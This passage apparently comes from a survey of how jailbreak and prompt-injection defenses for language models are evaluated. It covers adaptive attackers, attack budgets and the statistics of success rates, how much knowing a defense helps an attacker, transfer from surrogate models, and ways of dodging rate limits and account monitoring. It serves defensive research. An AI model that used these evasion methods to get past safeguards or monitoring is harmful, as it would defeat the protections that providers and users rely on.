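Recent work on prompt injection shows fixed attacks losing effectiveness. *SIR* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. A fixed handwritten injection succeeded 16% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 4% on the newer Opus 4.8 and 0% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An automated attack that refined its text within each task but carried nothing over to the next succeeded 14%, 8% and 6% of the time on the same three models. SIR's own attacker, which improves with experience, kept a substantial success rate on all three. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) rebuilt several published attacks as fixed templates, and recent models resisted all 40 attempts.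 Some of the original attacks had trained or revised their prompts, so the use of fixed templates probably explains part of that failure.

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether current models had become immune to prompt injection or the attacks had become outdated. At the time, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for less than 1% of attacks replayed from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. Siren, the only open-source adaptive attacker they could reproduce, also had little success, even on older models.

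They then built an attacker from teams of AI agents. Each team starts with a different strategy, and the agents test their own injections, post notes on a shared board and look at the best attempts so far. This attacker's injections succeeded even on models that had seemed robust, and every target was less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack. The low success rates of replayed attacks had therefore made the models look much more secure than they were.

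Kurakin and colleagues used harmless goals, such as getting an agent to record someone's health data while it booked a tutoring session. This tests whether a model ignores injected instructions separately from whether it recognizes danger, but a model that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse a harmful one. They also disabled the protections that Gemini has outside the model itself, so the results don't show how often the attacks would work on the finished product.

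Other attackers improve by updating their weights. *Red-TTT* (2026) keeps training its attacker while it works on each behavior. With 120 samples, this raised the average success rate to 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for an attacker with fixed weights. OpenAI trained *GPT-Red* alongside a varied group of defenders. It rewarded the attacker for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. After this training, GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5.

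### Will defenses just fit the new standard?

Designers can fit their defenses to any public standard, even unintentionally. This happened with GCG, and AutoAttack had a similar weakness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that AutoAttack's changes to images were easy to detect, and that other existing attacks did better than AutoAttack once a simple detector was in place.

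OpenAI used *GPT-Red* to train GPT-5.6, so the attacker is no longer an independent test of that model. A low success rate against GPT-5.6 could partly reflect the model's training against this particular attacker. Training against a strong attacker is a sensible way to improve a model, but measuring the improvement requires a different attacker.

The top three CIFAR-10 models in an early version of RobustBench's ranking apparently didn't score well just because of quirks in AutoAttack. Their robust accuracies under AutoAttack were about 65% to 67%, and the best additional attacks lowered these figures by at most 0.06 percentage points. But the additional attacks came from the models' own designers and included AutoAttack as a component, so they weren't an independent check.

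An attacker that trains against each new target is harder for a defense to overfit to than a list of prompts, because it can adapt when the defense changes. But IHO always sends a single 32-token message. A defense could learn to handle short prompts and remain vulnerable to long conversations, which produced most of the human jailbreaks in Li and colleagues' study.

It is harder to tune a defense against AI agents that redesign the attack each time, but their results are also harder to compare. In *Claudini*'s practice task, Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, while GLM-5.1 failed to beat the best published attack that had been tuned automatically. Two papers could therefore follow the same procedure with different agents and report very different success rates for equally strong defenses.

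A standard attacker is still useful even though designers can fit their defenses to it. If it breaks a defense, that shows the defense is weak, however closely the designer fitted it to the attacker. AutoAttack showed that dozens of defenses were less robust than claimed. A defense that survives may be strong or may only be fitted to that attacker, and telling which requires an attack its designer didn't prepare for.

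To keep the standard strong, testers also have to replace the attacker as better models appear, and success rates from the old attacker can't be compared with those from the new one. RobustBench could handle this by re-running stored models, but testers of commercial language models often can't because companies retire the old versions.

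## Attacker budget and how it changes the result

After choosing an attacker, a tester must decide how long to run it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, plain requests sent once succeeded on 0.6% of behaviors against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the attack randomly changed characters in the requests, it succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A paper could report any of these figures as the model's attack success rate (ASR), so the rate means little unless the paper also states the budget.

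### What to count

Testers measure budgets in several units, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Exposure to the provider's rate limits and abuse detection | The length of each call and the work done before it |
| Attacker-model calls | Work by the model that writes the prompts | That model's size and the cost of training it |
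| Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs | Total computation, whatever the hardware | Who pays for it, and the true figure for closed models |
| Money | What the attack costs to run at current prices | Price changes, free access and unpaid labor |
| Human hours | Skilled work that no program did | Differences in skill, tools and prior knowledge |

He et al. count target calls because every black-box attack makes them, testers can observe them directly, and providers restrict them with rate limits and account suspensions. They count every response the target generates toward the attacker's budget, including refusals, blocked responses and responses from any warm-up phase, so ten responses to one request count as ten calls.

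Two attacks with the same number of calls can require very different amounts of computation. Unless the provider stores earlier computation, the target model has to reprocess the whole conversation at each turn. If all turns are equally long, a ten-turn conversation requires the target to process 55 turns' worth of text, compared with ten for ten separate messages of the same length.

A budget in dollars is easier to compare with what a real attacker could spend. Running Best-of-N with 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 in 2024 and succeeded on about half of the behaviors. But a dollar figure goes out of date whenever the provider changes its rates.

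Human effort is the hardest part of an attacker's budget to compare with the rest. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* keeps it separate from computing, because a handwritten template takes almost no computing to run but someone may have to write a new one for each target. The expert times in the section on human red-teamers count human effort but leave out the computing that the experts' tools used.

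### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Suppose each attempt at a behavior succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Two defenses can both show a 1% success rate at one attempt, and a test with one attempt per behavior can't distinguish them, even if their rates differ at larger budgets. Suppose every behavior has *p* = 1% under the first defense. Under the second, half of the behaviors have *p* = 2% and the attack never succeeds on the other half. After 100 attempts per behavior, the ASR is 63% for the first defense and 43% for the second. After 1,000 attempts, it is almost 100% for the first and 50% for the second.

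For a given average *p*, the ASR after many attempts is highest when every behavior has the same *p*. When some behaviors are harder than others, extra attempts are partly wasted on the easier ones, which the attack would have broken anyway. Putting the average single-attempt rate into the formula then overstates the ASR.

Some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* ranked requests by the number of attempts each one needed, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. *Depth, Not Breadth* shows how much this variation matters for comparing defenses. On the open model Gemma 2 9B, a defense called SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a separate safety classifier stopped 95.6%, so attempts succeeded about 20 times as often against the classifier. But after 100 attempts per behavior, the attacker had broken 12 of 100 behaviors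 with SAGE in place and 10 with the classifier.

If the successful attempts had been spread evenly over the behaviors, the formula would predict about 18 broken behaviors for SAGE and 99 for the classifier. The classifier's failures must have been concentrated on a few behaviors that the attacker could break repeatedly.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Best-of-N's random character changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack suffixes. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM was ahead after one attempt, but the character changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the character changes had succeeded on 92.6% of behaviors and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

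### Estimating the rate at another budget

A tester who has drawn *M* responses for each behavior doesn't need a new experiment to find the success rate at a smaller budget *n*. If *k*<sub>d</sub> of the *M* responses for behavior *d* were successes, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}(n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left[1-\binom{M-k_d}{n}\Big/\binom{M}{n}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *n* responses picked at random from the *M* include no successes. For example, if a behavior has 2 successes in 100 responses, ten picked at random include at least one success 19% of the time. Averaging over every possible choice of ten gives a better estimate than running ten attempts once.

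For this to work, the tester has to keep drawing responses after the first success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that this was not done in the original Best-of-N experiments. Sampling ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. Stopping early distorts the observed rates, since a behavior with *p* = 10% that happens to succeed on the first attempt is recorded as one success in one attempt. Estimates from such data need a statistical model that accounts for the stopping rule.

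Estimating the rate at a budget larger than *M* is harder. The simplest method treats each behavior's observed success rate as its true *p* and applies the formula for repeated attempts. A behavior with *p* = 0.2% has an 82% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts. When that happens, the method predicts that the behavior will never break, although 1,000 attempts would break it 86% of the time.

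Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating how *p* varies across the whole set of behaviors. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large budgets, this gives

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx \bigl(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α depends on how many behaviors are nearly unbreakable, and a larger α means the ASR rises faster with more attempts. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of behaviors still unbroken. An attack that breaks 40% of behaviors in 100 attempts would then reach an ASR of about 70% at 1,000 attempts and 85% at 10,000.

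They tested the method on 159 HarmBench behaviors with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per behavior to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. Their largest error was an underestimate of about six points.

These predictions are for the judge's verdicts, and the judge's false positives also accumulate with more attempts. After 1,000 attempts with random character changes on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. This 9.6-point gap is larger than the typical prediction error.

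### Does success follow a power law?

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had already fitted a curve to its results, of the form

$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(N) = aN^{-b}$$

This is a power law, and it nearly matches Feng and colleagues' formula when the success rate is high. For text attacks, forecasts of the success rate at 10,000 attempts based on 1,000 attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

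*Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its statistical model, extremely hard behaviors are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so the exponent slowly rises with the number of attempts and the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any power law. Predictions made from at most 100 altered prompts per behavior were still accurate at 10,000. But most of the tests added random noise to the embeddings of five small open models instead of changing characters, so the result may not apply to every attack of this type.

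Both curves approach 100% as attempts increase, so neither allows for behaviors that an attack can't break at all. The second defense in the example above, by contrast, stays at 50%. In 100 attempts, a behavior with a *p* of 0.1% would usually produce the same data as one with a *p* of 0. Any forecast far beyond the tested budget therefore depends on an assumption that the test can't check.

### A hundred attempts of what?

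Allowing 100 attempts helps some attacks more than others. In July 2026, *Depth, Not Breadth* tested two attacks with 100 attempts per behavior against Llama 3.1 8B with SAGE, which asks the model to assess each request before answering it. One attack made random character changes to the plain request, and the extra attempts raised its success rate by 3.0 percentage points. The other sent the same version of the request each time, disguised as a programming task, and its success rate rose by 62.3 points, from 4.7% on a single attempt to 67.0%.

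Only 24 of those 67 broken behaviors produced an answer with operationally useful details, but that is still far more than the character changes achieved under any standard.

The code disguise stayed the same in every attempt, so the differences between attempts came from the defended model's randomness. SAGE's judgment of whether a request is safe is also sampled, so each new attempt is another chance for it to be wrong. With the target's randomness turned off, the attack's success rate fell much more against SAGE than against an undefended model.

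Against a classifier in front of the same model, variation in the prompts mattered more. Varying the prompt while holding the encoding constant raised the number of broken behaviors from 13 to 57. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same text, repeating a blocked prompt gains nothing.

The researchers first ran the fixed code prompt on a model with the temperature set to 0, so their hundred attempts were nearly the same attempt repeated. Any tester could make this mistake, and it was hard to notice because every stored response was genuine. They reran everything at a temperature of 1 and now recommend counting how many of a behavior's responses are distinct. In their corrected data, 97% to 100% were distinct. A low percentage isn't always a sign of error, because a filter may answer every blocked prompt with the same refusal.

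### Comparing attacks at equal numbers of calls

In August 2026, He and colleagues compared 11 black-box attacks by the number of target calls they used. They plotted the success rate of every attack except the handwritten templates at each budget up to 100 calls. On 200 HarmBench behaviors with Llama 3.1 8B as the target, two of the curves crossed:

| Target calls per behavior | TAP | Best-of-N |
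|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP's first few attempts are better than Best-of-N's random changes, but Best-of-N catches up by continuing to sample. At 100 calls, Best-of-N leads by only nine behaviors, which could partly be chance, but TAP's early advantage has clearly disappeared. Testing at five calls would therefore rank the two attacks differently from testing at 100, though both measurements would be correct.

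A single template from CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of the same behaviors with one call. PAIR and Best-of-N still hadn't matched that after ten.

An attack can make fewer calls to the target model by doing more work beforehand. ReNeLLM needed the fewest target calls of the search attacks, averaging 3.9 across five models. But its attacker model may rewrite a request up to ten times before sending anything to the target, because a separate filter checks whether each version still reads as harmful. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming generally needed more target calls and far fewer attacker calls. ReNeLLM is therefore the most efficient for an attacker trying to avoid the provider's attention, but not necessarily for one short of computing power.

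An equal budget doesn't guarantee that each attack performs at its best. He et al. ran PAIR as one stream of up to 100 rounds instead of the many short streams its designers chose. They also gave all the search attacks a small attacker model with 7 billion parameters. PAIR might have made better use of 100 calls with its original design or a stronger attacker model.

### Counting computation instead

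Ehghaghi and colleagues (June 2026) measure the attacker's budget in FLOPs, which puts gradient searches, attacker models and templates on one scale. They estimate the cost of running a model with *S* parameters on *L* tokens as 2*SL*. For one step of their version of GCG, this gives

$$C_{\mathrm{GCG}} = (128+3)\cdot 2S_{T}L_{\mathrm{prompt}} + 2S_{T}L_{\mathrm{reply}} + 2S_{J}L_{J}$$

where *S*<sub>T</sub> and *S*<sub>J</sub> are the sizes of the target and the judge. The first term covers the 128 candidates and the gradient, the second covers writing a reply, and the third covers judging it. A template attack pays only for the reply and the judge. PAIR pays for those and for its attacker model. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 250, GCG's search takes about 50 times as much computation as the reply.

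They then plot the success rate against the average computation spent per behavior, which they call a risk-compute curve. They summarize the curve by the computation at which an attack first succeeds on half of the behaviors. The table gives this figure in trillions of FLOPs for four versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, after successive stages of training.

| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
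|---|---|---|---|
| Before any instruction training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |

The second version was the hardest to break, and later training reduced the computation each of the three attacks needed. The templates needed the least computation on every version. An evaluation that used only GCG would have overestimated the computation needed to break the final model by a factor of about 20.

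Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps, so "not reached" means only that an attack hadn't succeeded on 50% of behaviors by then. GCG had succeeded on 31% and PAIR on 42%. The original GCG runs for 500 steps, so it might have passed 50% with more steps. The attacks also didn't receive equal compute, since ten template attempts use far less than ten GCG steps. None of the attacks was defense-aware, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who studies the target.

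Measuring FLOPs can also make large models look safer than they are. GCG needed 20 trillion FLOPs against the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study and 400 trillion, 20 times as many, against the largest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes more computation even if the attack needs no more steps. Some of the added resistance was real, because GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. The templates' success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

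A total for the whole model can also hide weak spots. On the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, reaching 50% with templates took about five times as much computation for harassment, the harm category that needed the most, as for cybercrime, which needed the least.

### Budgets for conversations

A multi-turn attacker can use its budget in more ways. It can continue the conversation, retry the last message, go back to an earlier turn, or start again with a new strategy. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much five published multi-turn attacks depend on these options. They first ran each attack as its designers had configured it, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then limited each attack to ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

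The table shows the results on GPT-5 with 159 HarmBench behaviors. The first two columns use each attack's own judge. The last column counts a success only if three different judges agreed.

| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
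| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lost 20 to 35 percentage points with the smaller budget. All three rely on going back or trying new strategies when a conversation fails. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, lost nothing, and its results on three other models changed by only a few points, so most of its successes probably come early.

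With the smaller budget and stricter judging, the two attacks that had looked strongest fell behind X-Teaming and Crescendo. Requiring three judges to agree may discard some real successes, so the last column is probably too low for some attacks. But Foot-in-the-Door fell from 65.4% to 7.6% entirely because the judge changed, so controlling the budget alone wouldn't have made the comparison fair.

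### Should the attacker's budget have a limit?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a tester shouldn't artificially restrict the attacker's computing power, since a short search may fail only because the tester stopped it. This follows the usual practice in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources. They accept defenses that, like encryption, rely on attacks needing too much computation, but only if the amount needed is beyond current technology.

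Ehghaghi and colleagues start from a different security tradition, which rates a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. In their view, a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the effort. Making attacks take a lot of effort could then protect a system as effectively as making them fail.

Testing a defense with a very large attack budget shows whether it can be called robust against a determined attacker, while measuring the resources needed to break it shows which attackers it is likely to deter. A company worried about curious teenagers and one worried about a foreign intelligence service could reach opposite decisions from the same measurements.

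An unlimited budget would make the first question trivial. A model that samples its answers gives almost every answer some probability, and for any *p* above 0, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, approaches 1 as *k* grows. Even Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search stopped at 800 queries per scenario. In practice, their position requires a budget large enough that an attack's failure is unlikely to be due to the limit.

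The case for counting cost is strongest when the provider can interrupt the attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failure the provider closes the attacker's account with probability *q*. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

With *p* = 1% and *q* = 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%, whereas an attacker who could keep trying would eventually succeed. Account closures are therefore a defense, and a test with unlimited calls would miss their effect. But with ten accounts, the attacker's chance rises to about 84%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get another account. Account closures also don't protect open models, which anyone can run privately.

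An estimate of the effort needed to jailbreak a model is only as good as the most efficient attack tested. After comparing the 11 attacks, He and colleagues combined several efficient techniques into a new attack, ReCode. With 20 target calls per behavior on GPT-5, ReCode succeeded on 85% of JailbreakBench's behaviors with an average of 7.2 attacker calls, compared with 31% and 26.0 calls for ReNeLLM and 50% and 45.0 calls for TAP. Similarly, when *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* added a long series of example conversations to each request, the number of attempts needed to break 74% of behaviors on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

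Attackers can also share costs. If a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and is used 1,000 times, the search costs $14 per use, and people who copy it from the internet pay nothing. The measured cost of an attack is therefore an upper limit on what the next attacker will have to spend.

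## What the attacker knows and can see

Two attackers with the same budget can get very different results if only one knows how the defense works. The usual labels, "white-box" and "black-box", describe access to the model but not other advantages, such as knowledge of the defense, and a reader can easily assume that a black-box attacker has none of them.

### Four separate advantages

An attacker may know the defense's design, for example from the paper that describes it, and may have the model's weights. Each attempt may return only a stock refusal, or it may return more information, such as a full reply, a filter's confidence score or the probability of every possible next token. The attacker may also be able to practice on a copy of the target, or on a similar model, where the defender can't watch.

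An attacker can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, someone who steals the design documents for a hosted chatbot's filter still sees only the chatbot's text output. An attacker who has downloaded an open model's weights may not account for the defense its developer trained into it.

GCG is often used in this second way. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, GCG had access to the weights of three defended versions of Llama 3 8B but succeeded on at most 10% of the training behaviors, while IHO saw only text replies and succeeded on more than half. GCG used the weights to optimize for its usual target, a reply that opens by agreeing, and this objective took no account of the defenses.

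The table compares what several attackers knew and received. The tests used different behaviors and budgets, so the only valid comparisons are between the first two success rates and between the last two.

| Attack | Defense | Knowledge of the defense | Feedback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Circuit Breakers | None used | Gradients and loss | 0% |
| IHO | Circuit Breakers | None used | Text replies, scored by a judge | 62% |
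| Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning | Circuit Breakers | Methods section of the paper | Replies, token probabilities and a classifier's score | 100% |
| Nasr and colleagues' search | MELON | None | Replies and a 1–10 rating | 76% |
| Nasr and colleagues' search | MELON | Paper and implementation | Replies and a 1–10 rating | 95% |

An attacker's feedback can include information that no outsider would have. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, a detector that must repeat a hidden key, the attacker's score depended partly on how likely the detector was to repeat the key, which can't be computed without the key. Their success shows that some prompts defeat the detector, but an outsider might have had much more trouble finding them.

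*AlcaTRAz* (2026) is unusually clear about what the attacker knows. It proposes a defense that rewrites each prompt according to a rule before the model receives it, and distinguishes attackers who don't know about any defense, attackers who know one is active, and attackers who know the exact rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the defense only against the first kind. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that the defense would withstand someone who knew the rule.

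### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system shouldn't have to be kept secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can easily replace, has to remain secret. If an army's security depends on a secret design, it needs a whole new system once the design leaks.

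The main argument for telling the attacker everything about a defense during a test is that the details may not stay secret. Researchers publish their designs. Companies often don't, but documents leak, employees change jobs, and attackers can work out a lot by probing. If a test keeps the attacker ignorant, its result may stop applying after a single leak. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defense in the system.

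Many language-model defenses have no obvious equivalent of a secret key. The rule in *AlcaTRAz* could serve as one if the defender could replace it easily and attackers couldn't guess it. Otherwise, the rule is part of the design, and testers should disclose it to the attacker.

Secrecy can also affect who looks for flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who choose which systems to examine, some to report flaws and others to exploit them. Suppose that examining a secret filter takes $1,000 worth of work and gives a 10% chance of being the first to find a flaw. A researcher who would earn a $5,000 bounty can expect $500 on average, which is less than the work costs, and stays away. A criminal who could sell the flaw for $50,000 can expect $5,000 and goes ahead. If the developer publishes the design and examining it becomes free, both have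 a reason to look.

Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, someone who would exploit a flaw is more likely to find it first in a closed system than in an open one. They assume that exploiting flaws tends to pay better than reporting them, that closed systems can be broken, and that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost. They don't model what happens after someone finds the flaw. For jailbreaks, the benefit of openness depends on whether the developer can fix what researchers report, and a patch that blocks only the reported prompt wouldn't help much.

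### When secrecy helps

Park and Park accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they claim that openness has larger benefits. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, similarly object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, but not to using it as one measure among many. Real attackers have limited time and money, so a secret that adds a week of work will stop some of them.

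How much secrecy helps depends partly on what the attacker learns from each attempt. The legal scholar Peter Swire included this factor in a model of when disclosure improves security (summarized in *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). Secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, for example, because people learn little from each phone call about whether anyone is listening. A chatbot answers every attempt within seconds, so an attacker can learn much faster.

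Secrecy is therefore most useful when the service reveals little per attempt, allows few attempts, and uses a defense that attackers can't obtain elsewhere. A company that puts a publicly available filter in front of its model gives up much of this protection, because an attacker who recognizes the filter can download it and compute its confidence scores even if the company hides them.

### MELON with and without knowledge of the defense

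Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON both with and without knowledge of its design, which allows a direct comparison. MELON checks the agent's tool calls against a second run, in which the agent's only task is to summarize the data. The check works best if attackers don't know about the second run.

The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B with no information about MELON. It happened to find injections that worked in the run with the user's task but not in the summary run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the search full information about MELON's paper and implementation. It soon began producing injections designed to act differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

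The paper gives both figures only in its text. The results table lists only the 95% for MELON on this model and doesn't indicate that the attacker knew the design. It also doesn't indicate what the attacker knew in the tests of MELON on three other models, where the search succeeded 71% to 89% of the time. A reader who used only the table couldn't tell that knowing the defense made a difference.

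The same search succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 3.3 without MELON. MELON lowered the success rate to 76% against the uninformed attacker and to 95% against the informed one, so about four-fifths of its apparent protection depended on the attacker's ignorance. But secrecy wasn't enough, since the uninformed attacker still succeeded in most cases. Human contestants, who also didn't know about MELON, produced 69 successful injections.

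If both rates come from the 80 scenarios in the table, the 19-point gap is about 15 scenarios, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap comes from one defense, one model and one search method. Knowing about the defense would have helped less against Spotlighting, which the search already beat 99% of the time on this model, and might help more against a defense that an uninformed search rarely breaks. The comparison also doesn't cover a version of MELON that changes its substitute request on every run, which would make that request more like a key.

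### How much each reply reveals

Nasr and colleagues considered scoring each attempt only as a success or failure, but concluded that this would make their search close to random guessing. A service that returns the same message for every refusal would give the search little more than this success-or-failure score.

Some attackers need less information. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs to know only whether each attempt succeeded. It can learn from its successes and apply what it learns to harder cases. Hiding everything except the outcome therefore hampers some attacks much more than others.

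Kurakin and colleagues also measured how much it helps an attacker to see the target's written reasoning. They ran their agent teams on 100 prompt injection scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. The first two columns show results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, and the last shows results with the more capable Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible | Reasoning hidden, stronger attacker |
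|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 32% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 8% | 13% |

The two-point gains could easily be chance, but going from no successes to eight against Gemini 4 Argon probably isn't. Hiding the reasoning protected the most robust model against the weaker attacker. But a stronger attacker more than made up for the missing feedback on all four targets, so a company shouldn't expect that protection to last as attackers improve.

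### Practicing on another model

An attacker who can't practice freely on the target may use a surrogate, which is a similar model. In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues computed GCG suffixes on an open model and sent them to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed commercial model. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench's behaviors. The success rate rose over the first few search steps and then leveled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of the suffixes and the target's robustness rather than a lack of computation.

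The paper is inconsistent about which surrogate it used. The surrogate is Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results but an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 in the description of the experiment. This matters because Qwen2.5-0.5B has about one-sixteenth as many parameters as the target and comes from the same developer, while the Tulu model is about the target's size and comes from a different developer. If the surrogate was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a search that took very little compute on this smaller model was enough to jailbreak the target on about one behavior in seven.

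Without a result for GCG run directly on Qwen3-8B, we can't tell how much the transfer reduced its success. The search also ran for only ten steps, too few to show where a full-length search would level off. Transfer attacks can succeed more than 15% of the time. IHO's attacker did far better against the commercial GLM-5.3-Flash after training on a Qwen model, although it had many more attempts.

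Attackers can also transfer strategies instead of finished prompts. Kurakin and colleagues let their agents collect successful strategies while attacking an older Gemini model, then use them against Gemini 3.8 Flash. This raised the weaker attacker's success rate from 9% to 27%, but made almost no difference when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker (65% and 66%).

Practice on the target itself helped more. When the agents started with no strategies but saved whatever worked on earlier scenarios, the weaker attacker reached 39% and the stronger one 95%. A test that resets the attacker before each behavior misses this kind of learning.

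### Open weights and hosted services

A developer who releases a model's weights gives attackers an exact copy to practice on. They can remove any filter or protective prompt around it, so only defenses built into the weights remain. They can attack those defenses with gradients, search over embeddings instead of text, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. *AlcaTRAz* excludes fine-tuning and changes to a model's internals from its threat model. That is reasonable for a hosted service that doesn't offer such access, but not for an open model.

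The developer of an open-weight model can't take the weights back after release, so attackers can keep trying for years, with methods that didn't exist when the developer tested the model. An evaluation of such a model therefore needs an attacker with full knowledge, full access and as much practice as the tester can give it.

A company that hosts a model keeps control of the weights and can change its defenses after an attack. A tester can reasonably let the attacker see only the model's text replies if customers see nothing more. The attacker should still know how the defenses are designed, since the company can't be sure of keeping that secret.

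### Defenses that act on the account

Hosted services also have defenses that act on the attacker's account. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. Monitoring can detect patterns across requests, such as a hundred variations on a question the model has already refused, and lead the provider to close the account.

These defenses are part of the target, but they are usually missing when researchers run a model on their own computers. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that unfold over long conversations, tests a single protective prompt and notes that commercial systems typically add filtering and monitoring, which its threat model leaves out.

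Query counts give a rough idea of what such tests miss. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 89% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, and its successes took a median of 20 attempts. If the service had cut the attacker off after 20 attempts, about half of those successes would have been lost, and the success rate would have been roughly 45%.

A defense that hardly changes the offline success rate may therefore still be useful in a hosted service. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON lowered the search's success rate only from 75% to 71%, but the median number of attempts before a success rose from 58 to 110. The median also rose on two of the other three models. Extra attempts matter little in an offline test, but on a monitored account each one is another chance for the attacker to be caught.

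Attackers can avoid some of this exposure. They can split 800 attempts evenly across 40 accounts. They can compute a suffix on a surrogate model and send the target a single message. In a prompt injection, they can practice on their own account and plant only the finished text where someone else's agent will read it.

Kurakin and colleagues' results show how hard it is to compare a model alone with a complete product. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and no protections outside the model, their agents succeeded on about 89% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 150 attempts. They also attacked the same model through Google's commercial service, with its protections on, and succeeded on 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. The protections may explain part of the difference, but the scenarios and the attempt limit also changed.

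Companies' monitoring catches some attackers. OpenAI, for example, suspended the account of IHO's developers. But the developers had little reason to hide, so the suspension doesn't show how well OpenAI detects people who try to hide. It may even support Park and Park's argument, since honest researchers tend to stop when a company bans them, while criminals can open new accounts.

An offline success rate can thus overstate or understate how often an attack would succeed against a hosted service. Best-of-N may send thousands of near-copies of one request, which a provider could easily notice. An expert who needs only ten varied messages would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer.

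## What a defense evaluation should report

Readers can allow for a weak attacker, a small budget or an error-prone judge only if the tester describes them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. They add that flawed comparisons often cannot be corrected later unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

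### A reporting form

| Field | What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and behaviors | The requests, how the tester chose them, and what counts as success | The rate applies only to similar requests, and acceptable requests inflate it |
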